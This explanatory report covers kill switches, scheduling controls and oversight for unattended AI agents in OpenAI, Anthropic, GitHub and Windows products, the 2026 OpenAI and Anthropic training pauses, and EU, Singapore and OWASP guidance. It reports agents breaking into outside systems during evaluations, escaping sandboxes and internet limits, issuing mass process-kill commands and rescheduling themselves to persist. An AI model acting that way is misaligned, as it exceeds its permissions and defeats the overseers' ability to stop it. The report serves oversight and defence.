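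Workspace agents are a better solution if the company starts them through the API. The company's own scheduler can then check the time and a single company setting before it sends a request, which gives the administrator a master switch for those runs. She also has to limit who can build agents, so that few people can add a schedule in ChatGPT, and keep the agents out of Slack, where a message could start one at 10 p.m.

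OpenAI queues API requests, so one sent at 4:59 p.m. may start after 5 p.m., when other runs may also still be in progress. The company using the agents could enforce the 5 p.m. limit by disabling their service accounts then, but this might interrupt a run halfway through changing a customer's record. Sending the last request at 4 p.m. and disabling the accounts at 5 p.m. would give most runs time to finish.

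Codex is harder to control because it runs on staff computers. Closing the app at the end of the day keeps new runs of project automations from starting, but someone has to remember to do it. A managed hook may be more dependable. This is a company script that Codex runs at a set point, such as before each shell command, and it could check the time and refuse the command after 5 p.m. `requirements.toml` can force Codex to use the hook, but the company has to install the script on every computer itself.

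OpenAI's sample hook covers only shell commands, so the administrator would also have to cover the agent's other tools. Even then, an automation could start at night and use paid capacity before the script blocked it. The script would also block a developer using Codex in person at 6 p.m., unless the company could reliably tell her session from an automation.

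## Switches by repository and by device in GitHub Copilot and Windows 11

Most of OpenAI's controls apply to the members of a company's workspace. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, has similar controls for its background coding agent, but a company can also turn the agent off for everyone in its repositories. Windows 11 has a setting that applies to a whole computer. These differences matter most for people only partly under a company's control, such as a contractor with his own subscription.

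### Copilot policies for licensed users

Copilot cloud agent works on a coding task in a temporary environment while the developer does something else, then proposes its changes in a draft pull request. The task is often an issue, which is a bug report or a change request. Since June 2026, the agent can also run stored tasks, which GitHub calls automations, on a schedule or in response to events in a repository, according to GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

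GitHub Copilot's agent is on by default for people who pay for a personal plan, such as Copilot Pro+, but on the Copilot Business and Enterprise plans an administrator must enable it first.

According to GitHub, a Copilot policy generally applies only to people who get their Copilot licence from the enterprise or organisation that set the policy. If a company leaves the agent off, its licensed developers presumably can't use it in outside open-source projects either. They can't use a personal plan instead, because GitHub cancels that plan when they join the company's.

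If a developer has licences from two organisations in the same enterprise and they set a policy differently, the less restrictive setting usually applies. For example, if the payments team turns the agent off, a developer may still be able to use it through her licence from the web team. If the licences come from separate enterprises, the more restrictive setting almost always applies.

An enterprise can also enable the agent only for organisations with a certain label, such as a region or compliance tier. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* warns that GitHub checks these labels only once, when the administrator configures the policy. If the enterprise later relabels an organisation as high-risk, the agent stays on there until someone changes the policy.

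### The block on repositories

GitHub's *Blocking agentic features in your enterprise* describes a separate toggle that blocks the agent in every repository the enterprise owns, including for people who have a personal plan or a licence from another enterprise. Enterprise owners and people with GitHub's "AI manager" role can use it.

Organisation owners have a narrower control, a list of the repositories where the agent is allowed. According to GitHub, they also have a separate "Allow automations" setting, which is on by default wherever the agent is available. Turning it off disables automations, but developers can still give the agent tasks by hand. The setting is therefore a master switch for the agent's scheduled and event-driven work, and OpenAI has no equivalent for timed ChatGPT tasks.

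### An outside contributor under each control

GitHub states that Copilot Pro+ users with access to an enterprise's repositories can use the agent there, and that the enterprise's licence policies don't restrict them. A contractor who pays for his own Pro+ plan and has write permission for a company's private repository can therefore assign the agent to issues in it, even if the company has left the agent off for its staff.

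The contractor can apparently set up unattended runs too. Anyone with write permission can create automations in a private repository, and the repository settings that could prevent this allow it by default. An hourly automation would start 24 sessions a day in the company's code, although the company's administrators may believe they have turned the agent off. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, an automation is private to its creator, so the repository's administrators can see the sessions it starts but not the automation itself. GitHub bills those sessions to the contractor, so the company may not notice them on its bill.

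If the enterprise turns on the block, the contractor can't use the agent in the billing repository. An organisation owner can also prevent this by leaving that repository off the list. Turning off "Allow automations" would stop the hourly runs, but the contractor could still assign issues to the agent.

The block covers only repositories that the enterprise owns. If the contractor keeps a copy of the code in his personal GitHub account, he decides whether the agent can work on it.

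| Person and place | Agent off for the company's licensed users | Agent blocked in the company's repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in the company's repository | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| Contractor with a personal plan in the company's repository | Can use it | Can't use it |
| Employee in an outside project's repository | Can't use it | Can use it if her licence allows |
| Contractor in a copy he owns | Can use it | Can use it |

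A contributor without write permission can't give the agent tasks under either control, but might still start a run by opening an issue that triggers an employee's automation. Automations ignore events from such users by default, though an automation's creator can choose to accept them. If the employee is allowed to use the agent, the licence policy won't prevent that run, but the block on repositories or the automations setting should prevent it.

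### Sessions in progress and saved automations

According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the Stop button ends a single session's run in GitHub Actions and keeps any commits the agent has already pushed. A message typed into the session only redirects the agent, and does so after the agent finishes its current tool call.

GitHub's descriptions of the block and the automations setting cover only whether the agent is available, not whether turning it off ends sessions that have already started. An administrator should assume that these sessions continue, as with Claude Code's toggle. She can find them in the enterprise's list of agent sessions from the last 24 hours and make sure someone stops each one.

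A session that continues for a few minutes usually does less harm here than in the sales manager's customer database. The agent normally proposes changes in a draft pull request, which the company can close. GitHub also doesn't run the repository's automated workflows on that pull request until someone with write permission approves them. The person who created the automation can't approve its pull requests. These protections are weaker if the automation's tools let it make direct changes, such as relabelling hundreds of issues.

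It is also unclear what happens to saved automations. GitHub's guide says they aren't available where the agent or automations are off, which suggests that they stop firing, but it doesn't say that GitHub deletes them. They might therefore start again when an administrator lifts the block. She can't check them first, because each is visible only to its creator, and their prompts don't go through code review, because GitHub stores automations outside the repository's files. According to GitHub's *Creating automations with Copilot cloud agent*, creators can disable or delete their own automations, so she would have to ask everyone with write permission to disable or delete theirs before she turns automations back on.

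### Agents started by workflows

GitHub can also run agents unattended through Agentic Workflows, which is in public preview. A developer writes instructions and a trigger, such as "daily", in a text file, and GitHub's command-line tool converts the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. The agent can be Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini. Unlike automations, these files are part of the repository, so an administrator can read them and see who changed them.

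GitHub's description of the cloud agent block doesn't mention these workflows, and they depend on different settings. Those that use Copilot and charge the organisation need two policies, one for Copilot CLI (the command-line version of Copilot) and one that allows it to bill the organisation. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) states that the billing policy is on by default if the Copilot CLI policy is already on. A company that allowed Copilot CLI for developers to use at their desks may therefore also have allowed it to run overnight. GitHub (2026) announced in July that the same policy covers workflows that call Copilot CLI directly.

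If an administrator turns the billing policy off, a workflow that relies on it still starts but fails when it sends its request to Copilot. A personal access token stored in the repository can bypass the policy. Workflows that use Claude, Codex or Gemini need their own keys, so the company would have to remove those keys to stop them. Turning off GitHub Actions for the repository would stop all of these workflows, but also the company's ordinary tests and deployments.

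By default, the agent in such a workflow can only read the repository, and whoever writes the workflow has to list any changes the agent may make. GitHub also limits each run to 1,000 AI credits, worth $10. Like the budget on Anthropic's scheduled deployments, this limit doesn't cap the total across runs, and GitHub Actions costs extra.

Several other agents have their own controls. Companies can run Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as agents on GitHub, and turning off Copilot cloud agent doesn't turn them off. The GitHub Copilot app can run automations on the user's computer or in the cloud, and GitHub lists the cloud agent policy as a requirement only for the cloud ones. Copilot CLI can use a model through the developer's own key, and enterprise policies don't control this, according to GitHub's *Administering Copilot CLI for your enterprise*.

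### The "Experimental agentic features" setting in Windows

In November 2025, Microsoft began giving Windows Insider testers a setting called "Experimental agentic features". Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* reported that users had to turn it on to use Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's programs, for example to rename a folder of files. The user can minimise the agent and do something else.

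The Windows 11 setting is off by default, and only an administrator of the computer can turn it on. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), it then applies to every user of the machine, including other administrators. If an office manager turns it on for herself on a shared reception computer, it is also on for the receptionist and the weekend temp, though they don't have to use an agent.

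Turning the setting on lets Windows create agent accounts, which are standard Windows accounts separate from the user's own. Windows can then give the agent different permissions and record its actions under a different identity. Claude Code's cloud tasks, by contrast, act under the user's name.

The agent works in an agent workspace, which in the preview is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The user can write a report on her desktop while the agent sorts photographs on the other one, and the agent has limited ability to see what she is doing. Microsoft chose a session because it keeps the agent apart from the user and uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox.

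As a side effect, Windows may warn a user who tries to shut down that someone else is still using the computer. Microsoft also lists a known issue in which the computer won't sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, so a user who walks away from a laptop expecting it to sleep may leave the agent running.

### Which folders agents can reach

Agents in the workspace can get read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Many people keep nearly all their important files in these folders. Agents can also use programs installed for all users and open folders that every account on the computer can access, such as public folders.

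At first, the only way to keep agents out of the six folders was to turn off the whole setting. In December 2025, Microsoft described newer preview builds in which each agent has its own page with three choices: always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. By default, Windows asks the user when an agent first requests access to the files. The choice covers all six folders, so a user who wants an agent to sort her photographs also has to give it access to her documents, unless she moves them elsewhere.

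"Always allow" matters most for unattended work, because the agent can open the files again with nobody present. It also fits poorly with a goal on the same Microsoft page that users approve all requests for their data and all actions the agent takes. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a weaker safeguard for Copilot Actions, which "may request" further approval for sensitive steps.

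### The risks Microsoft names

Microsoft warns users to understand the security implications before they enable an agent. It says models can hallucinate and produce unexpected results, which here could mean moving or overwriting the wrong files. It also says prompt injection through documents or parts of a program's window could lead to data theft or the installation of malware.

The workspace limits some of this damage because an injected agent would not automatically get administrator rights or access to the user's whole profile. But the separate account doesn't stop the agent from misusing files the user has allowed it to open, such as a tax return in Documents.

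Microsoft advises turning the setting off to limit access to the folders, but it doesn't say what happens to an agent that is already working. To be sure Copilot Actions has stopped, a user can also close the conversation or quit Copilot from the taskbar.

The setting controls the accounts, workspace and connectors that Windows provides for agents, whether or not the user is watching. Microsoft describes it as a security feature with no AI capabilities of its own. Calling it a master switch for agents on Windows would be misleading, because a program such as OpenClaw can run under the user's own account without any of these. The OpenClaw agent in Zenity's demonstration, which created a Windows scheduled task, would presumably have worked just as well with the setting off. It might also have had access to more files than an agent in the workspace.

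### Central enforcement and current status

Organisations can control the features behind the setting through device management software such as Microsoft Intune, or through Group Policy, the older Windows system for distributing settings. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced controls for the agent workspace and for agent connectors, the programs that give agents access to apps and system tools. According to Microsoft, each policy can leave the choice to the user, which is the default, force the feature on, or force it off.

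The policies apply to a whole device, so a company can't use them to allow the workspace for one person on a shared computer and forbid it for another. They work on the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not on Pro, which many small companies use. A company with Pro machines can still keep staff from turning the setting on by giving them standard accounts, since only an administrator can turn it on.

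The setting's status in late 2026 is less certain. Microsoft's support article, last updated in December 2025, calls it a preview, and the policy reference still limits the workspace and connector policies to Insider builds. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (April 2026) reported that agents on the taskbar had reached the last stage of testing before public release and would be optional and off by default. The report doesn't say whether the experimental setting controls them.

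*Microsoft Execution Containers* presents a newer way to contain agents on Windows 11 by policy, but it isn't clear whether this will replace the agent workspace. The Windows 11 Forum tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* describes a separate switch for automatic actions by Copilot Cowork, an agent feature in the Copilot app. The switch can cover one account or all users. An administrator who has left "Experimental agentic features" off should therefore check these newer features separately.

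### Protection for a person, a repository or a machine

A policy attached to a person suits a company that wants to control how its staff use agents on any project. It doesn't cover a contractor with his own licence, and it does little to control a workflow that runs on a Claude key stored in the repository, because the workflow doesn't depend on anyone's Copilot licence.

Blocking the cloud agent in a repository protects the code better, because it applies to everyone who works there. But it covers only that agent in that repository. The contractor can still download the billing software, have Copilot CLI change it on his laptop and upload the result.

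A device policy covers every account on a computer, which makes it useful for shared machines. It doesn't affect an employee's home computer or agents in the cloud. Microsoft sells Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent a Windows PC in Microsoft's cloud, and a policy on the employee's laptop would presumably not apply to that PC.

A rule's scope can depend on where a company installs it. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that prevents Copilot CLI and the code editor VS Code from skipping permission prompts. If the company keeps the setting on GitHub, it applies to people with the company's licence. Companies can also install managed settings directly on computers, where the rule would presumably cover a contractor using a personal plan on a company laptop.

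Neither version applies on the contractor's own laptop. The company can withdraw his access to the repository, which stops him from uploading more changes, but he and his agent can still work on the copy he has already downloaded.

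## How OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own agents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped whole classes of their own agents' work. They did so in internal research and testing, not in customers' products. Their staff controlled the models and the machines, which an administrator using ChatGPT or Claude Code does not. Most of the details come from the two companies.

The pauses affected reinforcement learning, evaluations and inference. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Evaluations use test tasks to measure what a model can do. Inference means running a model, for example when staff use it as an agent.

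| Stop | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | Internal use of one long-horizon model | Not stated; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | A cyber evaluation, the research models involved, and tool-using runs in research clusters | Varied by workload |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
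| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | External cyber evaluations of pre-release models | Less than six weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for most |

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had seen it take unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

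Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned these incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

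OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It published no figures and no pass mark. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, but it might not be a minor matter on a customer's server.

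### The July shutdown and the August training pauses

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI responded with a stop that it widened over several days, according to its technical report on the incident. On 20 July, the day after an alert, responders ended the active runs of ExploitGym, the evaluation involved, and blocked new ones.

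By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it. But the first shutdown had missed a little-used checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. Staff shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

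The same post, dated 18 August, announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which had already ended. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

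Part of the slowdown had a separate cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's existing rules for dangerous capabilities required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI had set those rules before anyone knew how capable Astra would be, but it wrote the new security requirements for its research clusters after the Hugging Face breach.

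### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This pause was broader than the August training pause. But it applied only to internal development, and ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. The pause therefore did not cover customers' scheduled agents.

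OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. Its count of 11 days starts on the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause after stopping the first run, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

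For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before restarting. But OpenAI both set the conditions and decided that it had met them. One reason to want an outside check is that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

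### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic stopped particular evaluations and training environments, rather than all work on a model. In mid-August, it said its most capable models did not need a pause if staff followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That position is compatible with its partial pauses.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July. A week later, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It also briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations. Both kinds were running again by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

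Before restarting internal evaluations, Anthropic added an automatic check that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and searched transcripts of recent evaluations for escapes.

For external evaluations, it asked testing organisations to commit to a list of practices. By default, cyber tests should have no internet access, and testers should confirm this before each evaluation. A monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Testers should also check that the task can be completed, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. The same check would help with office work. If the sales manager's nightly task depends on a mailbox that no longer exists, removing the task is safer than leaving an agent to search for a substitute.

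Anthropic had only partly lifted its pause on higher-risk training environments by 31 August. Most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review and others were waiting for an updated automatic check.

### Delays before a stop

A stop helps only after a person or monitoring system notices a problem. In June 2026, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, at least 32 days later, and the Australian government was notified in September. Stopping the agent on discovery could have prevented further access but not what it did in June.

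Monitoring helps only if people act on its warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Anthropic describes a similar weakness in its training, where reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

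For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. OpenAI says the current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, though that is the company's own judgement in hindsight.

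The September incident showed that a fast alert does not guarantee a fast stop. According to 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reported. That is about five times the 30 minutes allowed for the most serious alerts, although it isn't clear whether this alert was in that category.

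OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it alerts don't respond. Companies that run agents overnight need a similar automatic stop.

OpenAI's monitoring for Astra-class models in its products can pause or stop individual tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, a flagged task may pause until the user reviews it, while one started through the API stops. A flagged Codex automation could therefore wait all night for review. OpenAI warns that the monitor may also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

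### Choosing the scope in advance

OpenAI missed the checkpoint until 29 July, which shows why a broad stop needs an accurate list of what is running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of evaluation. Responders would then not have to work out during an emergency which runs belong together.

An administrator of office agents could prepare in the same way by recording which agents read email, which can change customer records and what starts each one. If she learns of a flaw in the mail connector, she can then stop every agent that uses it.

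The administrator also has to decide what may continue during a pause, and she can do this more carefully before an emergency than during one. OpenAI let smaller training runs and evaluations go ahead in August partly because it needed them to test its new safeguards. In a company, an agent that watches for intrusions might need the same exemption, but if it reads the same compromised inbox as the other agents, it should stop too.

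### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI's fix before its July restart was too narrow. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The evaluations would probably have stayed off longer if OpenAI had made restarting conditional on explaining what the agents were doing.

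After the breach, even OpenAI's lower-risk cyber evaluations could restart only once each workload met requirements for its environment, network access, monitoring and review. When OpenAI later moved Astra's workloads to more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

Anthropic had used a similar method in April, when it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and each of those needed repair and a new certification before it could enter another training run. Because each environment is certified separately, a faulty one does not delay the rest, and a general decision to resume does not reinstate it.

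For the sales manager's inbox task, the first condition could be that someone has found and fixed the cause of the agent's bad records. She could then watch the agent run once, letting it read mail and propose changes but not save them. If the proposals are correct, she could let the agent update ten records and check each one before restoring the nightly schedule.

The company also has to decide who can approve the restart. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity during an incident and who may approve restarting it. In a small company, anyone who notices the damage could be allowed to stop the task, while restarting it could require approval from the person responsible for the customer database.

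## Stop requirements in law and guidance, and what products document

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves when to stop and restart their agents. The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to be able to stop their AI systems, but only for uses that the Act treats as high-risk. Guidance from Singapore and from security organisations covers many more agents, but it is voluntary.

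### Which agents the EU rules cover

Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its autonomy. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and grading students. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

The sales manager's nightly inbox task presumably falls outside both lists, as do most uses of Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and an OpenClaw agent that sorts its owner's mail. An agent can work every night with full access to a company's files without being classified as high-risk.

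If a recruiter schedules the same product to rank job applicants every night, that use falls under Annex III. Using it only to file applications by date might not, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks. The recruiter's company could also take on the duties of a provider, normally the company that develops the system, because the Act gives those duties to anyone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose.

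None of these duties apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties of deployers (the organisations that use a system) start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The provider's duty to make a system stoppable starts on the same dates. The delay is 16 months for the recruiter's ranking agent.

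### Whether a scheduler switch is enough

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but the Act does not require anyone to watch every run. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that acts alone overnight would seem to need stronger measures than one that makes suggestions to a person. The provider can build these measures into the system, tell the deployer what to put in place, or do both.

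The person assigned to oversee the system must be able to monitor it, notice when it malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". The Act requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Suppose the recruiter's agent starts at 2 a.m. with 200 applications. It marks each applicant as shortlisted or rejected and emails the ones it rejects. At 2:20, after 120 applications, a manager notices that it is rejecting everyone whose CV is a scanned image. She turns off the scheduler, but the switch only prevents future runs, so the agent works through the other 80.

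Whether this switch satisfies Article 14 depends on what "the system" means, but a switch that lets the current run finish probably isn't enough by itself. Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, and this one is most clearly in use while it is rejecting people. Oversight under the Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the applicants at risk are the 80 still in the queue. A provider could argue that the system is the whole nightly service, which the manager has interrupted by cancelling tomorrow's run. The switch might also be enough for a run that lasts five seconds and sends nothing, since nobody could interrupt that in time anyway. Courts haven't had a chance to settle the question.

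A provider could also combine the scheduler switch with an instruction to disable the agent's account, which might count as a "similar procedure". The manager would then need permission to do both. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, an unofficial commentary, argues that people won't use an override if they have to go through a second team to reach it, and the same is true of a stop button. Only an organisation's owner can use Claude Code's toggle for cloud tasks, so a manager overseeing such a task at 2:20 in the morning would have to find an owner.

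For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An agent could search overnight, but any action on a match would have to wait for that confirmation. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

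### A safe state halfway through a set of edits

*EU AI Act Human Oversight* points out that halting in a safe state is a different engineering problem from stopping execution. If the manager could kill the recruitment agent's process at 2:20, the applicant it was working on might have a rejection email but still appear as active in the database. Article 14 gives no rule for this situation, so the provider has to define a safe state for each use.

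Database transactions can prevent some half-finished work. The database makes either all the changes in a transaction or none of them, so if the agent changes an applicant's status and cancels her interview in one transaction, a stop between the two steps leaves both as they were. The software around the agent can also check for stop requests only between applicants. Stopping then takes a few seconds longer, but it leaves 120 finished applications and 80 untouched ones.

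Rolling back a transaction cannot recall an email. The agent could instead put its rejection emails in a queue, and a separate program could send them at 8 a.m. after someone has checked them. The stop button would then have to hold the queue too, or the program would send the emails even though the agent was off.

A clean halt can leave the database consistent without undoing harm to the people in it. If the agent wrongly rejected 30 of the first 120 applicants, those 30 remain excluded from the job after it stops. To reverse the rejections, the manager needs a record of what the run changed and the previous values. The halt also has to last, but OpenClaw's default catch-up runs could end it.

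If an attacker controls the agent, letting it finish its current unit of work is the wrong choice. For example, if injected instructions have made it start sending applicants' passport scans to a stranger, it would finish sending them before stopping. Providers therefore have reason to also offer an abrupt stop that cuts off the agent's accounts immediately and leaves repairs for later.

### The deployer's duty to suspend use

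The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who oversees an agent that ranks job applicants lacks the required authority if her company doesn't allow her to stop it.

A deployer must suspend a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

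Suspending use means stopping runs in progress and preventing new ones, whether they are started by a schedule, an event, an API call or a person. The suspension might last for weeks, so a managed setting would be more reliable than a pause that any colleague can undo.

The Act is stricter about police searches of biometric recordings for a particular suspect. Police can start some searches and request authorisation up to 48 hours later. If a judge or other authority refuses, the police must delete the personal data linked to the search and stop "with immediate effect", so a switch that let a search already under way finish would not comply.

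Deployers must keep the automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. A company using OpenClaw for a high-risk task would therefore have to extend OpenClaw's seven-day default for run history. Without the records, it would be harder to find out which applicants a faulty run had affected.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's advice applies to ordinary office agents as well as sensitive uses. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026 and updated it in June. The digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework as guidance in its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations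 remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA recommends different kinds of stop for different situations:

| Situation | IMDA's wording |
|---|---|
| An agent malfunctions | "mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline" |
| Monitoring detects a possible failure | "stop agent workflow and escalate to a human supervisor" |
| A high-priority alert needs review | "temporarily halting agent execution until a human reviewer can assess" |
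| An agent malfunctions catastrophically or an attacker compromises it | "termination and fallback solutions" |
| Nobody can be reached for approval | "Denying action by default when approval infrastructures fail" |
| An organisation has deployed OpenClaw | "avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for extended periods" |

The advice to deny actions by default is the most useful for unattended runs. If the sales manager's agent tries to delete forty duplicate records at 2 a.m. while she is asleep, the software should refuse. IMDA may have had a breakdown of the approval system in mind rather than a sleeping supervisor, but it gives unreachable supervisors as an example.

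OpenClaw runs a check every 30 minutes by default, day and night, which fits badly with IMDA's advice not to leave it unsupervised for an "extended" period. IMDA doesn't define "extended", and it gives this advice for a product that it says launched with limited security controls. It doesn't object to unattended work in general. It considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and one of its case studies describes 26 agents that run around the clock at Stability Solutions, a blockchain company. When the company built an agent for outsiders to chat with, it had employees check their messages before the agent received them, so a message sent overnight can't start anything until an employee reads it.

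Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, decides which IT requests its agent may handle alone. It scores each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A switch that stopped only unattended work would mainly affect the requests handled without an engineer.

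Some stops don't need a person. The security company Cyber Sierra uses an agent to fill in compliance questionnaires, and automatic checks compare its answers with the evidence. If the answers still fail after three rounds, the software ends the attempt. The checks would work just as well on an unsupervised overnight run, but they catch only the errors their developers thought to test for.

IMDA prefers approval requirements in the software to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Summer Yue's account of her deleted inbox is an example of an agent "forgetting" an instruction. IMDA also warns that staff may lose the ability to do critical work by hand as agents take it over. If nobody in the sales team remembers how to update the customer database, the manager will hesitate to turn the agent off.

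The guidance on stopping does not cover stored schedules. If a company takes a faulty agent offline, as IMDA recommends, the agent's scheduled task could start again when the agent comes back. IMDA separately advises organisations to give every agent its own identity and track them all in one central system, which helps because an administrator could also record each agent's triggers there.

### OWASP and NIST

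OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP describes the list as practical guidance with contributions from more than 100 experts. The entry most relevant to stopping agents is "rogue agents". OWASP (2025) cites the "Replit meltdown", a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database.

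*OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security vendor Aikido, lists kill switches, sandboxing and behaviour monitoring among the defences against rogue agents. It also notes that such agents may persist across sessions. A kill switch that ends only the current session would therefore not stop an agent that has scheduled itself to run again, as the hijacked NanoClaw agent did.

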